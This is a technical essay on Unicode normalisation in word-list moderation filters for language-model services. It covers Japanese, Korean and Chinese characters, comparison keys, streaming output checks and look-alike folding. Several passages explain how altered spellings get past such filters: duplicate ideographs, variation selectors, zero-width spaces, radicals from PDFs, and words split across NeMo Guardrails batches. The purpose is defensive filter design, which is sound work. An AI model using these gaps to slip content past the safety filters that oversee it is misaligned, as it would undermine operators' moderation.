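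The benchmarks don't show how a model would handle U+FA19, the duplicate of 神. The duplicate looks more like the ordinary character to a reader than a split character does. But if a model's tokenizer doesn't normalise the duplicate, the model may have had little training on it, so it could be easier or harder for the model to recognise than the characters Wang and colleagues tested.

Neither benchmark included a string filter, so 75.7% also isn't an estimate of how many altered words one would catch. Designers can predict how a filter will handle compatibility ideographs if they know whether it applies NFC. They would still need to know how often these characters occur in real messages, and how often a learned classifier catches words that the filter's word list misses.

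## What legitimate text can normalisation damage?

If a program stores or displays normalised text, it may change the form of a character in someone's name or turn 2³ into 23. If a filter keeps the original and uses the normalised text only for comparison, the text is unchanged, but the filter may match a word the writer never used. With Han characters, the harm from NFC is mostly changed character forms. False matches come mainly from broader merging, such as treating simplified and traditional characters as equal.

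### Characters in Japanese names

Japanese law limits which characters parents can use in a child's name. In *日本の人名用漢字と漢字コードの齟齬*, a paper on the mismatch between name characters and computer codes, Yasuoka and Yasuoka count 2,136 characters in general use and 863 more for names, 212 of them permitted variant forms. The rules treat the old and new forms of the 示 element as different, so parents can choose between the two for some characters. The "grass" element 艹 has only one form on the list.

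Many of the older forms are compatibility ideographs. Lunde's 2012 proposal for variation sequences includes a table of 89 compatibility ideographs and marks more than half as name characters. These include U+FA19 and U+FA4C, the duplicates of the two characters in 神社 ("shrine"), and U+FA4F, the older form of 祐 (*yū*).

Suppose a couple register their daughter as Yūko, writing *yū* with the older form of the character, U+FA4F. NFC replaces it with U+7950, which in a typical Japanese font has 礻 on the left instead of 示. She can still read her name, but it no longer matches the form in her family register.

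This can happen without anyone deciding to change a name. SuikaWiki's *Normalization Form C*, a page of technical notes, quotes a warning to editors of Japanese Wikisource, an online library. The site's software applies NFC whenever an editor previews or saves a page, so an older form of 神 becomes the ordinary one. The notes also list a request to remove NFC from web forms in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser.

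A chatbot whose tokenizer applies NFC can make the same change. If someone asks it to write a letter to Yūko, the letter will almost certainly use the newer form of her name.

### Names in official records

Japan's local governments have had to decide which of these differences to keep. Their systems use about 2 million characters, according to an estimate cited in a Digital Agency study group's report, *地方公共団体情報システムにおける文字要件の運用に関する検討会報告書* (2024). Many are custom characters that a municipality drew for its own system, for example to confirm a person's identity strictly. Other computers can't display them without the right font. The agency's slides for local governments, *文字要件説明資料* (2023), add that some people regard the character in their name as part of their identity.

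Most of the differences turned out to be unnecessary. According to the slides, the Ministry of Justice collected about 1.63 million characters from the suppliers of family-register systems, or about 700,000 after removing repeats. It matched some 550,000 of these to an existing government set of about 60,000. Of the remaining 150,000, only about 10,000 were needed for the registers, and the government added those to the set.

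Failing to merge characters can also cause problems. The Ministry of Justice's *文字整備作業の概要* gives the example of Hanako Kōda (幸田花子), who moves her family registration to another city when she marries. The two cities have drawn the 幸 in her name with slightly different stroke lengths and given it different codes, AA01 and BB01, so their computers treat it as two characters. The ministry's solution is to use 5E78, the Unicode number of the ordinary 幸, for both.

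People don't always agree on which characters to merge. The Digital Agency's study group found that different suppliers' tools, and different staff members, had matched the same custom character to different standard ones. The agency has since issued *文字包摂ガイドライン* (2025), a guideline on which shapes may count as the same character. The study group also expected the shapes of some people's names to change on residence certificates and tax notices, and wanted the government to explain that this was only a difference in design.

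The new systems record names using the full set of about 70,000 characters. For convenience, a table converts copies of the names to JIS X 0213, which has 10,050 characters, for smartphones and for outside systems with no agreed character set.

These records can contain private-use code points, which a filter may not recognise. Unicode reserves some ranges for private use, where it will never assign characters and anyone may define their own. In December 2025, Hakamata, an engineer at the electronics company NEC, reported in the talk *行政事務標準文字を使いこなそう* that characters without an international code were still in a private-use area. For example, one name in the Digital Agency's slides contains U+10016D. No normalisation form changes such a code point, and a filter can't identify the character it stands for without the government's table.

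Variation sequences would preserve many of the other shapes, but about 40% of the suppliers told the Digital Agency that they might miss the March 2026 deadline if they had to support these sequences. The study group therefore recommended private-use codes for those shapes as well, but only inside a system.

Libraries also have to choose between keeping a variant character and replacing it with a common one. Japan's National Diet Library, in *文字の取扱い基準に基づく対応を行った文字一覧* (2025), lists characters that needed special treatment in its catalogue, including 㬶 (U+3B36), which a major dictionary treats as the same character as the common 浩. In records made between December 2011 and December 2020, the library may have replaced 㬶 with 浩. It has entered 㬶 unchanged since January 2021, but 浩 in an older record could stand for either character.

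### Korean readings

The Korean duplicates look the same as the ordinary characters, so NFC doesn't visibly change them. What it removes is information about pronunciation. 樂 has four code points, one for each reading in the Korean standard:

| Code point | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U+6A02 | *ak* | 音樂 (*eumak*), "music" |
| U+F914 | *nak* | 樂園 (*nagwon*), "paradise" |
| U+F95C | *rak* | 娛樂 (*orak*), "entertainment" |
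| U+F9BF | *yo* | 樂山樂水 (*yosanyosu*), "love of mountains and rivers" |

NFC maps all four code points for 樂 to U+6A02. A program that reads text aloud or converts it to the Korean alphabet can then no longer look up the sound from the code point, but it usually doesn't need to, because the whole word determines the reading. Converting the text back to the old Korean encoding is a bigger problem, since every 樂 would get the code for *ak*.

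The Unicode Consortium doubts that people ever used these distinctions reliably. It says users would probably apply U+F951, a rarer duplicate, inconsistently because "there is no visual way for them to make the correct distinctions". The same reasoning applies to 樂. South Koreans also seldom write in Han characters.

Many Korean input programs let a person type a syllable and then choose a Han character with that sound, and they may insert the code point for that reading. Someone who types *i* and picks 李, the surname usually spelled Lee in English, can end up with U+F9E1 instead of the ordinary U+674E. The character looks right, so the person has no reason to suspect a duplicate.

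### When one stored form helps readers

The Chinese Text Project replaces duplicate code points in the text it stores, so that a search for 不 finds every 不 in the library. If a reader enters the duplicate, the site converts the query and finds the same passages. The duplicate still has a dictionary entry, with a warning that the library uses the other code point.

The library merges two characters when distinguishing them would not be useful. It also merges forms with the same meaning if the difference is too small to make out reliably in the surviving texts. Its list therefore differs from Unicode's. It merges 説 with 說 and 内 with 內, which NFC keeps separate, but omits U+FA4C, the duplicate of 社.

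The policy suits people who look up passages in early Chinese books, but it would work much less well for a register of living people, who know which form of a character they use in their names and may object to another.

Oshima (2024), in *DHSJRにおける漢字字体の正規化の試み*, describes a more cautious approach in a database of historical Japanese readings of Chinese characters. Some contributors had typed old character forms and others new ones. The database now keeps what each contributor typed in one column and has an extra column in which 249 new forms are replaced with old ones.

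Oshima left out eleven sets of characters because the choice between old and new could change the word. The modern 弁, for instance, corresponds to three older characters: 辨 ("to distinguish"), 瓣 ("petal" or "valve") and 辯 ("speech"). 芸 is the modern form of 藝 ("art"), but it is also an old character for a fragrant herb. An eighth-century library in Nara was called 芸亭 (*Untei*), after the herb, and automatic conversion would change the name to 藝亭.

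### What NFKC loses

NFKC can change what a text means. Dürst gives the example of 2³ = 8. NFKC turns the raised 3 into an ordinary digit, so the equation becomes 23 = 8.

Circled numbers cause similar errors. In a Japanese list, ①2名 means "item 1: two people". NFKC removes the circle without adding a space, which leaves 12名, "twelve people". It also turns 2¼ into 21⁄4, which looks like twenty-one quarters.

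Squared words usually keep their meaning when normalised, although ㌀ becomes the wider アパート ("apartment"), which may no longer fit in a narrow table. Some squared units can produce false matches. NFKC turns the single character ㎡ ("square metres") into m2, so a company's filter that ignores case and lists a competitor's product called M2 will match an advertisement for a flat of 50㎡.

NFKC also treats similar characters inconsistently. Dürst points out that ④ is a compatibility equivalent of 4, but ➃, a circled 4 from a different set of symbols, is not. A designer therefore can't rely on NFKC either to remove every circle or to keep every one.

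Because of these losses, the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly. It compares them to changing text to upper or lower case, which helps a program find the core of a word but may be wrong for the text itself. NFKC and NFKD also prevent text in many older encodings from being converted to Unicode and back without loss. The Consortium considers them safer where the permitted characters are already restricted, as in variable names in code.

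### One simplified character for several words

A filter that folds traditional characters into simplified ones can't distinguish 后 ("queen") from 後 ("after"), because 后 is also the simplified form of 後.

Suppose the filter lists 王后 ("queen"), and someone in Taiwan writes 國王後來去了神社, "the king later went to a shrine". The message doesn't mention a queen, because 國王 means "king" and 後來 means "later".

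| Step | Text | Does it contain 王后? |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 國王後來去了神社 | No |
| After NFC or NFKC | 國王後來去了神社 | No |
| After folding to simplified | 国王后来去了神社 | Yes |

The match spans the end of one word and the beginning of the next. The same sentence written in simplified characters would match even without folding. Folding extends this ambiguity to traditional text, where the spelling had distinguished the words.

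干 is harder still, because it corresponds to three traditional characters:

| Traditional | Simplified | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 干涉 | 干涉 | to interfere |
| 餅乾 | 饼干 | biscuit, with 乾 for "dry" |
| 樹幹 | 树干 | tree trunk |

A gardener in Taiwan might write 樹乾了, "the tree has dried out". After folding, this becomes 树干了, and a filter that lists 树干 ("tree trunk") finds a match. A person could easily tell the two apart in the original.

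A program that displays the folded text also introduces spelling mistakes. The 乾 in 乾隆, the title of the Qianlong Emperor, doesn't mean "dry" and keeps its form in simplified Chinese. A simple table that always replaces 乾 with 干 would change the title to 干隆. This particular mistake is harmless in a filter that folds both its list and the message, because both contain the same misspelling.

Merging variant characters can also cause false matches in search tools. Takada, Sheng and Yamada, in *網羅性を志向しない異体漢字対応テーブル*, describe a table of variant characters for a search system shared by Japanese humanities institutes. They distinguish variants that derive from the same character from those that writers merely used in place of one another. They deliberately left out variants that could bring up unexpected results, especially those of the second kind. A researcher can skip an irrelevant result, but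 a false match in a moderation filter may block someone's message.

### Ordinary words with radicals in them

Making a PDF can introduce unusual code points. For example, the ordinary character 一 ("one"), U+4E00, looks the same as the Kangxi radical U+2F00. Lunde's article *U+4E00 versus U+2F00* (Adobe, 2013) explains how one can turn into the other.

A font contains a table that maps each code point to the glyph a program should draw. In mainstream Japanese fonts, U+4E00 and U+2F00 both map to glyph 1200, which works well on screen because the two should look alike. But a program that makes a PDF may have access only to the glyphs and have to recover the text from them. Glyph 1200 could have come from either code point, so the program has to pick one.

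Lunde tested this with a document that contained the ordinary character 一 (U+4E00) and the radical ⼀ (U+2F00) once each. Adobe's page-layout program InDesign, which has direct access to the original text when it makes a PDF, kept both characters. The PDF from Microsoft Word for Mac 2011 contained U+4E00 twice. Lunde noted that other versions of Word might produce U+2F00 twice instead, which would replace the ordinary 一 that the writer typed with a radical.

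In *Create PDF, why KANJI 9AD8(高) will be changed to 2FBC(⾼)* (2019), a thread on Adobe's user forum, someone reported the same effect with 高 ("high"), which became the radical ⾼ in PDFs made with the font Meiryo UI. Searches for 高 then failed. The user didn't see the problem with MS Gothic and attributed the difference to Meiryo UI using one glyph for both characters. Another user tried it with Word 2016 and standard settings and got the ordinary 高.

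Official documents contain these characters too. Okayama Prefecture's *地方公共団体の基幹業務システムの統一・標準化について* (2023) is a set of slides about, as it happens, standardising local government computer systems. The text that a program extracts from the PDF has radicals in many everyday words:

| Word | Radical in the extracted text | Does NFKC restore the word? |
|---|---|---|
| 統一 ("unification") | U+2F00 for 一 | Yes |
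| 地方 ("region") | U+2F45 for 方 | Yes |
| 行政 ("administration") | U+2F8F for 行 | Yes |
| 住民 ("resident") | U+2EA0 for 民 | No |

The last one fails because U+2EA0 belongs to the CJK Radicals Supplement, which NFKC mostly leaves alone.

Even specialists' documents are affected. *日本語文字コード入門* (Kusunoki, 2025) is an introduction to Japanese character codes, yet in the text extracted from its PDF, four of the ten characters in the title are encoded as radicals.

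Chinese has the same problem. In *Why text like "心角" will have strange code point*, a post on a forum for the typesetting program Typst, LRoInT (2025) asked why a rule to replace 圆心角 ("central angle") had no effect, and wondered whether the program had a bug. Another user explained that the text contained the radicals for 心 and 角 instead of the ordinary characters.

A filter that treated unusual code points as evidence of evasion would flag many of these people, including someone who pasted a page of Okayama's slides into a chatbot for a summary, a Korean who typed the surname Lee, and parents who used the registered form of their daughter's name. Counting the unusual characters wouldn't help much, because the slides have several in a single paragraph and someone disguising a word may need to change only one.

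The code points can still help a moderator work out why a word got through or where a document came from. For blocking, a filter works better if it converts each radical to the ordinary character and then checks the words as usual. The words in Okayama's slides would become 統一 and 住民, and the filter would flag them only if they were on its list.

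## Where in the system should normalisation happen?

A language-model service should normalise a copy of each message, search the copy for listed words, and leave the original unchanged. The filter then finds every canonically equivalent spelling of 神社 ("shrine"), and names stay as their owners typed them. A service could instead normalise the original text or refuse text that isn't normalised, but both cause problems in conversation.

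### The Unicode Consortium's two strategies

The Unicode Consortium describes two ways to build a system that treats canonical equivalents consistently. In the first, every component gives equivalent outputs for canonically equivalent inputs. In the second, every component keeps text in one form, NFC or NFD, and the system rejects or normalises any text that is not in that form, either where it enters the system or at each component.

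A string filter can follow the first strategy exactly. If it compares the NFC version of a message with the NFC version of its list, both spellings of 神社 always get the same result. But a language model may answer the two spellings differently unless its tokenizer applies NFC.

The second strategy depends on where the system's edge is, and a language-model service has several. Text arrives from the user, from documents the service retrieves and from tools the model calls, and the model itself can write a character that isn't in NFC. A service that normalises only the user's messages would miss text from the other three sources.

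| Rule | Cost | Safety | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component respects equivalence | Changes to every component | Good for filters, uncertain for the model | Nothing |
| Reject at the edge | One check | Misses text that enters elsewhere | The whole message |
| Reject at each component | A check at each | High | The whole message, or the model's reply |
| Normalise at the edge | One pass | Misses text that enters elsewhere | Some character forms |
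| Normalise at each component | A check at each, and an occasional pass | High | Some character forms |

The Consortium also describes a mixed rule, under which components may label text as normalised. The next component normalises unlabelled text and rejects falsely labelled text. This saves little work in a safety filter, because an outside program could attach the label to any text, so the filter would still have to check the text.

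### Rejection suits names better than messages

Rejecting unnormalised text works well for identifiers, such as account names or the names of the tools a model can call. Identifiers are short, programs have to compare them exactly, and whoever creates one can usually pick another. *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), recommends that names used only inside a program contain nothing but printable ASCII, the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. Normalisation never changes ASCII text. W3C wants names that people see to allow other scripts. A sign-up page that accepts Japanese account names could show the NFC version and ask the user to confirm it.

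A chat message is different because its sender may not be able to correct it. They may have pasted a page from an old Japanese document, or typed the Korean surname Lee and got U+F9E1 instead of the ordinary 李. Most people wouldn't understand an error message about normalisation, and the character would look correct to them. Retyping it might not help, because the same input program could insert the same duplicate. If the service also rejected unnormalised text in its own output, it would discard a whole reply because of one old-fashioned character.

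### A separate copy for comparison

W3C advises people to write in NFC where they can, but says programs must not change the normalisation of text they read or pass on, because the text may depend on its unnormalised form. The exception is when the change is a side effect of another operation, such as converting an old encoding. W3C also forbids any operation that depends on normalisation unless the program has first checked or normalised the text. A program can obey both rules by normalising only inside the matching step.

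The normalised copy is called a comparison key. The filter makes one for each listed word and one for each message, compares the keys, and throws the message's key away. In outline:

```
make_key(text):
    key = NFC(text)
    positions = for each character of key, its range in text
    return key, positions

list_keys = the key of every listed word

on_input(message):
    original = decode(message)
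    key, positions = make_key(original)
    matches = find(list_keys, key)
    save original, with the range of each match
    if there are matches: follow the service's policy
    otherwise: send original to the model

on_output(pieces):
    waiting = ""
    for each piece:
        add decode(piece) to waiting
        settled = the part of waiting that later text cannot change
        key, positions = make_key(settled)
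        if find(list_keys, key): redact or stop, using positions
        ready = the part of settled before any unfinished match
        show ready, and remove it from waiting
    at the end: check and show whatever is still waiting
```

W3C's draft is mainly about web formats, and it recommends matching names in those formats without normalisation because authors need predictable results. If a page's style sheet and its code spell a name differently, the author can notice the fault and fix it. A filter can't rely on the writer to fix a mismatch, because the person who typed the message has never seen the filter's list.

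The software described in *Institutional Books* (2026), which cleans up the text of scanned books, uses a similar arrangement. The published text is in NFC. To decide whether two passages are the same, the software makes a second copy, applies NFKC, removes line breaks and simplifies quotation marks. It uses this copy only for comparison and never stores it or shows it to readers. The project aims to fix the published text's encoding without changing how it visibly reads. NFC achieves that for accented letters, but it can still replace the older form of 神 with the newer one. A chat service that stores the original text avoids this replacement.

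Since nobody reads the key, it can also merge more than NFC does, which is a separate decision about false matches.

### What the model receives

The outline sends the model the original message. A service could send the NFC version instead, but this matters only if the tokenizer doesn't already apply NFC. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of multilingual models whose tokenizer does. The developers chose NFC partly because it slightly reduces the number of tokens per word. They had a "big concern" about NFKC, which turns raised digits and joined letters into separate characters, and they considered NFC free of such losses. NFC does preserve raised digits, but it irreversibly replaces compatibility ideographs.

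Irreversibility is also the usual objection to normalising in a tokenizer, according to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), a paper on how tokenizers divide text. It reports that several common tokenizers wrongly separate a letter from a combining accent that follows it. NFC fixes many of these cases by merging the two into one code point, while the paper's own method keeps each accent with its letter without changing the code points. The paper's method would help with a Japanese カ followed by a combining voicing mark, but it wouldn't make U+FA19 match U+795E.

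The original text is better for some ordinary requests. A person who wants a letter addressed to Yūko may care which form of her name appears in it. A programmer may paste two characters that look alike and ask why a search for one doesn't find the other. If the service has applied NFC, the model receives the same character twice and will probably say they are identical.

The NFC version uses characters that probably appeared more often in the model's training data. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect language models, notes that without normalisation a vocabulary can contain two tokens that look the same but differ in their bytes, such as two versions of é. The model then has to learn the meaning of each one separately. Sending the NFC version to the model also gives it the same characters as the filter, so a moderator can reproduce a decision from a single string.

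Sending NFC text to the main model doesn't help the string filter, because the comparison key already catches the duplicate characters. The original text is therefore a sensible default for the main model, provided tests show that the model handles the duplicates well. The NFC version is better suited to a learned classifier. Nobody sees the classifier's input, so normalising it can't make a name appear wrong, and a small classifier is more likely to have trouble with rare characters. If a service sends NFC text to the main model, it can still get names right in formal letters by inserting them from the user's record after the model has written the rest.

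A tokenizer may also normalise text further than NFC does, so the filter should search the text that the tokenizer produces, because the model reads that text. Running the tokenizer's own normalisation steps is safer than approximating them. Programmers who rebuild a tokenizer face the same problem. For example, Microsoft's tokenizer library for .NET includes a file, *SentencePieceNormalizationStep.cs*, that reproduces a model's chain of normalisation steps to match the reference version's results exactly. The *Normalizers* manual for Hugging Face's tokenizer library describes normalize_str, a function that shows what a given step does to any string.

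### Decode first, then normalise

W3C gives an order for comparing two strings:

1. Convert both to Unicode code points.
2. Expand any escapes, which are codes that stand for a character.
3. Normalise.
4. Apply any further rules specific to the application.
5. Compare the code points.

The second and third steps are easy to reverse by mistake. JSON, a common format for exchanging messages between programs, can write the duplicate character U+FA19 as the six characters \ufa19. All six are ASCII, so normalisation doesn't change them. If the service normalises before decoding, U+FA19 appears only after normalisation has finished.

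A program can also decode too much. W3C's general rule is to expand escapes at the level on which the user is working. Someone who pastes a web page's source code and asks about an escape in it wants the model to receive the escape, not the character it represents. The output filter needs to check the reply as the reader will see it, which means checking the decoded version if the chat window displays HTML.

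Most messages are already normalised, so the Unicode Consortium recommends running the quick check first, even in systems that normalise everything. A message that passes can be used as its own key, and its character positions stay the same.

When a message fails the check, the program doesn't have to normalise all of it. ICU, a widely used software library for Unicode text, has a function that returns the end of the part that is certainly normalised (Scherer, 2009, *normalizer2.h*). This is always a point where the text on either side can't interact. In 我想去神社 ("I want to go to the shrine"), written with the duplicate characters 神社, the normalised part is 我想去. The program copies that part and normalises only the rest.

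Memory use is also predictable, because the Consortium guarantees that converting a string to NFC at most triples its length. A program that accepts messages of up to 4,000 bytes therefore needs at most 12,000 bytes for the key.

### Finding the match in the original

A filter that only blocks messages can ignore positions. One that masks a word or highlights it for a moderator has to find the word in the original, where it may be in a different place. Take ガイドと神社 ("a guide and a shrine"), in which the writer's software has stored each voiced katakana as two code points and used the duplicates for 神社:

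| Character in the key | Position in the key | Position in the original |
|---|---|---|
| ガ | 1 | 1–2 |
| イ | 2 | 3 |
| ド | 3 | 4–5 |
| と | 4 | 6 |
| 神 | 5 | 7 |
| 社 | 6 | 8 |

The filter finds 神社 at positions 5 and 6 of the key. If it masked those positions in the original, it would remove ド's voicing mark and the word と ("and"), and leave 神社 visible. With the table, it masks positions 7 and 8.

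losLab's *Unicode-Safe PDF Text Search in Delphi*, an article by a software vendor, explains how to build such a table. Each unit of normalised text carries the range it came from in the original. When one character splits, its parts inherit its range, and when several combine, the result covers all of their ranges. A match runs from the smallest starting point to the largest end point among its characters.

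If the key goes through more than one step, the program has to combine the tables. ICU records the lengths of the edits at each step and can merge two such records into one that maps the final key directly to the original. In the language-processing library Apache OpenNLP, however, steps that rely on Java's standard NFC and NFKC functions can't report their edits, according to the manual page *Interface OffsetAwareNormalizer*. Hugging Face's normalize_str doesn't keep the positions either, though its companion function, normalize, does.

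Mixing up bytes and characters is a common mistake in these tables. *07 search geometry*, a set of notes on a redaction tool, describes a search function that returned byte positions, although the developer had built the table with one entry per character. The error would not show up in English text, where each letter is one byte. In 我想去神社, the word 神社 starts at the fourth character but the tenth byte, so the lookup goes past the end of a table with only five entries.

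Matches can also end in the middle of a visible character. In losLab's example, a search for "cafe" runs on a text that stores é as an e and a combining accent. The first four code points match, and replacing them leaves a stray accent. losLab offers an option that accepts a match only if it begins and ends at the boundary of a whole visible character. A safety filter shouldn't copy this rule unchanged, because an invisible variation selector after 神社 would then hide the word. The selector belongs to the same visible character as 社, so the match would end partway through that character and the filter would discard it. The filter should instead keep the match and extend the mask to cover the selector.

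### Replies that arrive in pieces

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language models, handles words split between two pieces of a reply by carrying some text over from one check to the next. By default, it checks 200 tokens at a time together with the previous 50, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If 神 is the last token of one batch and 社 is the first of the next, the second check includes both.

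The defaults have two weaknesses for a word list. First, the user receives each batch before the check runs, so the filter can stop the reply but can't remove a word already on the screen. A developer can change that setting, but this adds a delay. Second, the filter can miss a long entry that is split across two batches. A phrase of 20 rare characters, each stored as three byte tokens, takes 60 tokens, and if 55 of them fall in the first batch, the next check lacks the first five.

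According to NVIDIA, batches of 200 to 256 tokens give more context to checks such as detecting made-up facts, while batches of 128 reduce the delay but are more likely to miss a problem that spans two batches. A string filter can avoid most of this trade-off because it needs no context beyond the listed word. It only has to hold back text that might be the start of a listed word. If 神社 is on the list and the model has written 我想去神, the filter can show 我想去 and hold back 神. If 社 comes next, the filter has a match. If 奈川 comes next, the word is 神奈川 (Kanagawa, a Japanese prefecture), and the filter shows all three characters. The text held back is always at least one character shorter than the longest entry on the list, apart from any characters that normalisation might still change.

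Those characters matter because a filter that checks too early can find a word that isn't there. Suppose the list contains イカ ("squid") and the model writes イガ ("chestnut burr") with a separate voicing mark. If a piece ends just before the mark, the filter sees イカ and stops the reply. It should wait until the next character shows that カ is complete. Han characters don't require this wait. Scherer's documentation lists functions that test whether a program has to wait after a given character, and one that normalises a new piece and joins it correctly to the previous text.

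The wait could in theory be very long. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a digit followed by 10,000 umlauts and a dot below. Normalisation moves the dot to just after the digit, so a program has to read 10,003 characters before it can output anything. For systems with limited memory, the Consortium defines a stricter format, which breaks up any run of more than 30 combining marks with an invisible character. The result is no longer equivalent to the original, but in this design only the key would change.

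A tokenizer in the code of Open Se Cura, an open-source project from Google, can process text in pieces. It produces the same tokens wherever the text is divided, and links each token to its bytes in the original. A filter should likewise find the same matches wherever a reply is divided. Its developers can test this by cutting sample replies at every possible point and comparing the matches.

### Keeping Unicode versions in step

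Two components that both apply NFC can disagree if their Unicode data differs, although this is unlikely to affect the compatibility ideographs. losLab's software avoids the problem by including its own Unicode 15.1 tables instead of calling the operating system's functions, so it gives identical results on Windows and Linux. However, someone has to replace the tables when a new Unicode version matters.

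A provider may not be able to choose the Unicode version a tokenizer uses, but it can run the Consortium's test cases, *NormalizationTest.txt*, through every component and compare the results. This has become more useful since Unicode 16.0, which added characters in three scripts (Kirat Rai, Tulu-Tigalari and Gurung Khema) that behave in a way no earlier characters did. Some of them change in NFC depending on what comes before them, and the Consortium warns that programs with shortcuts based on the older behaviour may normalise them incorrectly. None of these scripts is East Asian, but a multilingual service may encounter them.

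The list's keys also need to be rebuilt after a library update. If the old library didn't support a character in a listed word, the new one may rewrite that character in every message, and the old key would then stop matching. Rebuilding all the keys takes little time, even for 10,000 entries.

Unicode's stricter normalisation procedure, which stops with an error at any unknown character, would expose such differences immediately. It suits systems that must store exactly the same string for many years. In a chatbot, it would reject a message containing an emoji too new for the server to recognise. A filter should therefore record the unknown character, leave it in the key and continue.

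## How far beyond standard normalisation should matching go?

A filter can go a little beyond NFC with almost no downside by deleting variation selectors and converting stray radicals to ordinary characters. Broader rules catch more altered spellings, but they also make the filter treat more unrelated words as identical. They can still be useful if a match that depends on one triggers a closer check rather than an immediate block.

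All these rules are kinds of folding and belong in the comparison key, which nobody reads. The table lists them roughly in order of risk.

| Layer | A spelling it newly matches | A false match it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | 神社 ("shrine") with the duplicates U+FA19 and U+FA4C | Practically none |
| Deleting variation selectors | 神社 with U+FE00 after each character | Practically none |
| NFKC_Casefold | Half-width ｶﾞｲﾄﾞ for ガイド ("guide") | 50㎡ for a product called M2 |
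| Radical table | 小麦 ("wheat") with the radical U+2EE8 | Few, mainly from doubtful entries in the table |
| Variant tables | 大學 for 大学 ("university") | 國王後來 ("the king later") for 王后 ("queen") |
| Visual look-alikes | 入口 ("entrance") with katakana ロ as its second character | 個人ローン ("personal loan") for 人口 ("population") |

"Practically none" means no more false positives than the ordinary spelling causes. A filter that lists 神社 ("shrine") will flag messages from tourists as well as from the people it was meant to catch, with or without NFC.

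The last two layers cover different cases, so a designer can adopt one without the other. For example, 大學 and 大学 mean the same thing but look different, so they do not belong together in a table of look-alikes.

### Invisible characters and NFKC_Casefold

NFC leaves 16 different strings for 神社, but deleting the variation selectors reduces them to one. Deleting them loses almost nothing that matters for matching, because a selector normally affects only a character's shape.

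The program should delete the selectors before it normalises for the last time. If a selector stands between カ and a combining voicing mark, NFC can't combine the two into ガ until the selector is gone. A program that normalises first and deletes afterwards leaves them as two code points in the key, so it misses any listed word with ガ.

Unicode also defines a much broader mapping, NFKC_Casefold. It applies NFKC, removes differences between capital and small letters, and deletes "default-ignorable" characters, which are normally invisible. These include the variation selectors, so the mapping also covers the first two layers. To apply it, a program replaces each character with its listed result, which may be empty, and then converts the whole string to NFC.

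In the standard's guide to its character data, Whistler (2026) describes NFKC_Casefold as designed for identifiers, such as account names. Running text contains characters that identifiers usually don't, such as ㎡ and circled numbers, and these cause most of the false matches in East Asian text.

Deleting invisible characters can make different words identical in other languages. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026) gives an example from Persian, which uses an invisible "non-joiner" to stop two letters from connecting. The same six letters mean "names of" without the non-joiner and "a letter" with it. NFKC_Casefold makes the two identical, so a filter that lists one will also match the other. A multilingual service could keep the non-joiner in its keys for Persian entries and delete it everywhere else.

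A filter that removes spaces can still miss invisible characters. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break. Whistler notes that Unicode originally classed it as a space but later moved it to the class of format characters. A program that strips only characters classed as spaces would therefore leave U+200B in the middle of a word, while NFKC_Casefold removes it.

### Radicals and variant tables

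Unicode's radical file, *EquivalentUnifiedIdeograph.txt*, maps the radicals that NFKC leaves unchanged to ordinary characters. It would restore the 民 in 住民 ("resident") in the text extracted from Okayama's slides. Whistler describes these ordinary characters as the "most reasonably equivalent" ones, and the standard treats the file's mappings as informative, which gives them a weaker status than the normalisation mappings.

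Choosing those equivalents wasn't always straightforward. Davis found candidates partly by searching for characters that consist of a radical and no further strokes. For the radical 田 ("field"), his draft lists seven, including 由 ("reason"), 申 ("to state") and 电 ("electricity"). Treating all seven as equal would make a filter confuse several everyday words, so filters need the finished file, which has one target per radical.

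A mapping can be wrong for some texts even when it gives a character only one target. Davis's draft matches the "meat" radical, U+2EBC, to 肉, the full character for "meat", although the radical looks like 月 ("moon"). If a PDF program used U+2EBC in place of 月, this mapping would produce the wrong word. Such cases should be rare, but they are a good reason to test the table on real PDF text.

Variant tables have a much greater effect, because they change common characters. A table that merges 學 with 学 applies to every Chinese or Japanese text about schools. Unicode also classes most Unihan fields as provisional. Whistler warns that the Consortium may change or remove provisional data in any version, and advises against using it in programming interfaces. A filter should therefore use its own reviewed copy of the table, with the source version recorded, instead of loading the latest Unihan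 release.

Unihan's source information can help with that review. Jenkins and his colleagues wanted a supporting document listed for each z-variant or spoofing pair, because authorities disagree and practice varies by place. A designer could accept one set of sources for Japanese entries and another for Chinese ones.

A program can merge variants and still keep track of which form the writer used. A proposal on variant searching in the Unicode Consortium's document archive uses the example of the surname 吳, which also appears as 吴 and 呉. It would register a variation sequence for each ordered pair of forms, or *n*(*n* − 1) sequences for *n* forms, so six here. A search engine would convert all three forms to the same base character with different selectors, then ignore the selectors when comparing. Any form would match, and the selector would still identify the original. A filter can do the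 same with private labels in its key, without registering anything.

Combining tables can merge more characters than their designers intended. NFKC turns the Kangxi radical at U+2F03 into the ordinary character 丿. A copy of the Swift compiler's code hosted by Google includes a look-alike table that maps both 丿 and katakana ノ, one of the most common characters in Japanese, to a forward slash. The compiler uses this table to explain typing mistakes in code, where a stray ノ was probably meant as a slash. If a filter applied NFKC, the radical table and this table in turn, the Kangxi radical, the forward slash and ノ would all become the same character.

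### The skeleton algorithm

Unicode has its own procedure for finding look-alikes. It turns each string into a "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are equal. Hadley and Pournader define the core of it in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, a character or sequence chosen to stand for everything that looks like it. Unicode lists the prototypes in *confusables.txt*. The prototype of œ, for instance, is o followed by e. A character without an entry is its own prototype.
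4. Apply NFD again.

The full version first rearranges the text into the order a reader sees it in, which matters for Hebrew and Arabic. A program can skip this step for left-to-right text with no right-to-left characters.

Here are the steps for 神社 with variation selectors and for 神社 with the duplicates:

| Step | With variation selectors | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Input | U+795E U+FE00 U+793E U+FE00 | U+FA19 U+FA4C |
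| 1. NFD | U+795E U+FE00 U+793E U+FE00 | U+795E U+793E |
| 2. Delete ignorable characters | U+795E U+793E | U+795E U+793E |
| 3. Replace with prototypes | Prototypes of 神 and 社 | Prototypes of 神 and 社 |
| 4. NFD | Same skeleton | Same skeleton |

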